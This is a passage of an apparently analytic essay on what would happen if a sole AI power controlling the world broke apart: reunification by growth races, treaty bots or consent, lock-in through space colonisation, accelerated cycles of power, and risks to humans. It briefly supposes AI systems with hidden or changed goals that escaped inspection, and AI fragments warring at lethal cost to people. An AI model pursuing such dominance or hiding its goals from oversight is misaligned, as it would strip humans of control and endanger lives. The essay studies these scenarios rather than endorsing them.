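The belief that unity is rightful could be stronger or weaker than in China. If every fragment still had the original power's goals, they might reunify without conquest, using the kind of prearranged procedure that Finnveden and colleagues suggest for distant colonies. If the goals had diverged, each fragment might regard itself as the only true heir and refuse to compromise. A conqueror would also have to replace all the AI officials that were completely loyal to their own fragment, because they would not change sides as Chinese officials could.

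### Bostrom's hypothesis

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, with one decision-maker at the top. His main historical evidence is a trend towards larger organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He expects surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to strengthen this trend, although wider use of cryptography could hinder forms of singleton that need strong central control.

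The trend is weak evidence about what would happen after a fall. Europe's many small lordships merged into a few dozen states over the centuries, but nobody restored the Roman Empire. The hypothesis is also compatible with an interregnum of any length, because its only timeframe is "eventually".

Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers more than conquest by one ruler. A singleton could arise if all the advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, or if a moral code spread that had its followers favour one another. Once enough powers followed the code and could detect cheating, the others would have a selfish reason to join. Chinese dynasties did not reunify the empire this way, but the method may suit the fragments of a fallen AI power better than conquest, because they could inspect one another's software for signs of cheating.

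### When a small lead widens

A fragment might also come to dominate without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the observation that national economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the richer one stays the same number of times richer. But if AI does all the work, output can pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output, and the growth rate itself may rise as the economy grows. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

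Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Suppose one fragment produces 60 units and all the others, which trade only with one another, produce 40 between them. With k at 1/6,000, the equation gives:

| Year | Largest fragment | All the others | Largest fragment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
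| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The largest fragment's output would become infinite in year 100, so the equation must fail before then. It shows only how a moderate lead could become overwhelming while growth is still accelerating.

A fragment would need more than half of total output to win this race. One with 25 percent would lose to the fragments holding the other 75 percent if they traded freely with one another. Even a fragment with more than half could find it costly to cut itself off, since no country today can make advanced chips alone. Forethought thinks a leader might accept that cost because fast growth would soon make up for it.

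Copying is the more serious obstacle, because followers can imitate inventions that the leader had to discover. This is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* tentatively concludes that a leading country could do so only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems replaced the people who know the secrets. That seems right for human spies, but a fragment's rivals would still know a great deal about the software they had all recently shared.

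A coalition could pass the halfway mark more easily than a single fragment, but its members would have to worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal powers outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them.

The timing of the break-up matters even more. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects one country or alliance to pull far ahead because a small lead could become decisive during an explosion of AI capability. A sole AI power that fell after thousands of years would probably have finished that explosion long before. Its fragments would have few inventions left to make and little room for accelerating growth, so a small lead might stay small. Self-reinforcing growth is therefore a good reason to expect reunification only if the power falls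 early.

Unclaimed resources could still upset the balance of power. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a fragment that captured much of the rest could become far more powerful than the others, even with the same technology. Bostrom and Shulman think a race to grow to overwhelming military dominance may be more likely than an immediate attack with heavy losses. The winner could then coerce the others with little effort.

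### Equal fragments and binding treaties

When a human empire fell, one successor state could end up with the best administrators and craftsmen. Software can be in every fragment at once, so AI fragments might begin with almost equal technology, which would remove one common reason for a quick conquest. But if wars were easy to win, luck would give one fragment the first few victories, and each victory would add to its resources. Equal technology would keep the fragments separate for long only if they also had strong defences or a treaty.

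Treaties might be much easier to enforce than in the past. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two distrustful parties build to enforce an agreement. The parties could build one together and make it transparent to both, but this fails if one party plants a hidden flaw that the other cannot find. Or the less skilled party could design the system and the more skilled one inspect it, if the less skilled party can build something good enough. Fragments with equal technology should find both methods easier than unequal powers would.

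But they would have a special reason for distrust. If the original power fell because some of its systems had hidden or changed goals, its own inspections had already failed. A treaty bot also needs a treaty to enforce, and Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help parties reach an agreement than that it would help enforce one.

A treaty would not necessarily preserve division either. A treaty that only banned war would leave several independent powers, but one that gave all the weapons to a common enforcer would create a new sole AI power without conquest. Better enforcement therefore makes reunification by force less likely and reunification by consent more likely.

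### Strong defences and distant colonies

If defending territory took far fewer resources than attacking it, several powers could coexist indefinitely. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill argues that this pattern could end once there were no major technologies left to invent. If defence had the advantage at that point, no new weapon would overturn it. Attack could have the advantage instead, and nobody knows which is more likely.

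Defence seems most likely to win in space, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances to reach a prepared enemy. MacAskill suggests that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever settles them first could hold them for as long as they liked.

Finnveden and colleagues give dispersal as an example of lock-in. If many independent groups sent out waves of colonists in different directions, it could become permanently infeasible for a single power to control them all. Even a fragment that reunited Earth might never catch colonists who had left at close to the speed of light. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton while independent colonies remained within reach.

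The departure might not take long. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at such speeds to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A sole AI power would have good reason to forbid unauthorised launches, but no one could enforce the ban everywhere during an interregnum. Once the technology existed, even a short division might make reunification impossible beyond the solar system. The main exception would be if the power had already settled the reachable stars with colonies that shared its goals, which might help restore unity.

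### How fast it could happen

AI could shorten both the cycle and the gap between one dominant power and the next. Finnveden and colleagues note that transistors can send signals orders of magnitude faster than human neurons. Wars and shifts of power depend largely on social processes and new technology, and faster thinking would speed up both. If wars and shifts of power sped up in proportion to thinking, people would live through a lot of turmoil in a single year.

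Turchin and Korotayev's model can illustrate how faster growth would shorten the cycle, although it is doubtful that an AI power would follow such a cycle. In the model, with a population that could double in about 46 years, one cycle took about 240 years and the crisis at its end about 25. If AI systems and their machines doubled every year instead, and every other rate in the model also rose 46-fold, the cycle would take about five years and the crisis six or seven months. Scaled the same way, the average Chinese interregnum of 74 years would shrink to about 19 months.

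A common estimate is that an automated economy would double every year. *The industrial explosion* argues that robot factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production now doubles more slowly, about every three years on average across types of robot. A shortage of precision gears currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year.

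Thought could speed up far more than construction. If AI systems thought a thousand times faster than people and everything else sped up equally, the 240-year cycle would take about three months. That is too short for the number of factories to double even once, because mines, power stations and factories take time to build, and machines that use more energy also have to get rid of more heat. If a war destroyed nine-tenths of the machines, replacing them would take more than three years if their number doubled every year, and about ten if it doubled every three years. The negotiations and cyberattacks of an interregnum might therefore be over in days, while rebuilding took years.

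An AI power spread across several stars would still face long communication delays. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years. To a system that thought a hundred times faster than a human, the wait would be like 850 years. Faster thinking would in this sense make an empire larger, because more could go wrong at the edge before news reached the centre.

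Faster thinking also might not speed up politics by the same amount. Modern societies make far more decisions each year than medieval ones did, without an obvious matching rise in the number of wars. AI systems might use their extra speed to consider each decision more carefully.

### A second chance for humans, or a war over their heads

A break-up would restore some protections that people lose under a single power, such as the chance to flee to a rival or point to better treatment there. Rival fragments might offer people rights in return for support, much as medieval kings bargained with nobles and cities. If the fallen power had fixed bad values in place, its end would also reopen questions that had seemed settled.

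How much people could gain would depend on what the fragments needed from them. *The industrial explosion* predicts an early stage in which AI directs human workers, before robots replace them. If the power fell during that stage, workers could strike or choose sides. A war that wrecked the robots might also make human labour scarce and valuable again, as the Black Death did in England. If the machines could run and repair themselves, people would have little to bargain with unless they still controlled some of the weapons or computers, or at least one fragment cared about them for its own reasons.

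The first reason for pessimism is the weapons. Truthdig's *The Dangers of Fighting Wars With AI* warns that AI systems could end up fighting one another and destroy all human life in the process. They could do this without intending to. Finnveden and colleagues explain that a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive several years without sunlight by using nuclear or stored energy, and that biological pandemics would not threaten it. A fragment of a fallen AI power could therefore risk darkening the sky or releasing a disease with much less harm to itself than any human government would suffer. The wish to capture machines intact would discourage bombing, but a cyberattack that shut down power and water could still kill many of the people who relied on them.

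A short interregnum would make it harder for people to use whatever chance they had. The United States took about 21 months to get from the opening of its constitutional convention in 1787 to a working government under the new constitution. An interregnum of 19 months would end before people could do the same. They would have a better chance if they had already agreed on institutions and kept some machines under their own control, but a sole AI power might have allowed neither.
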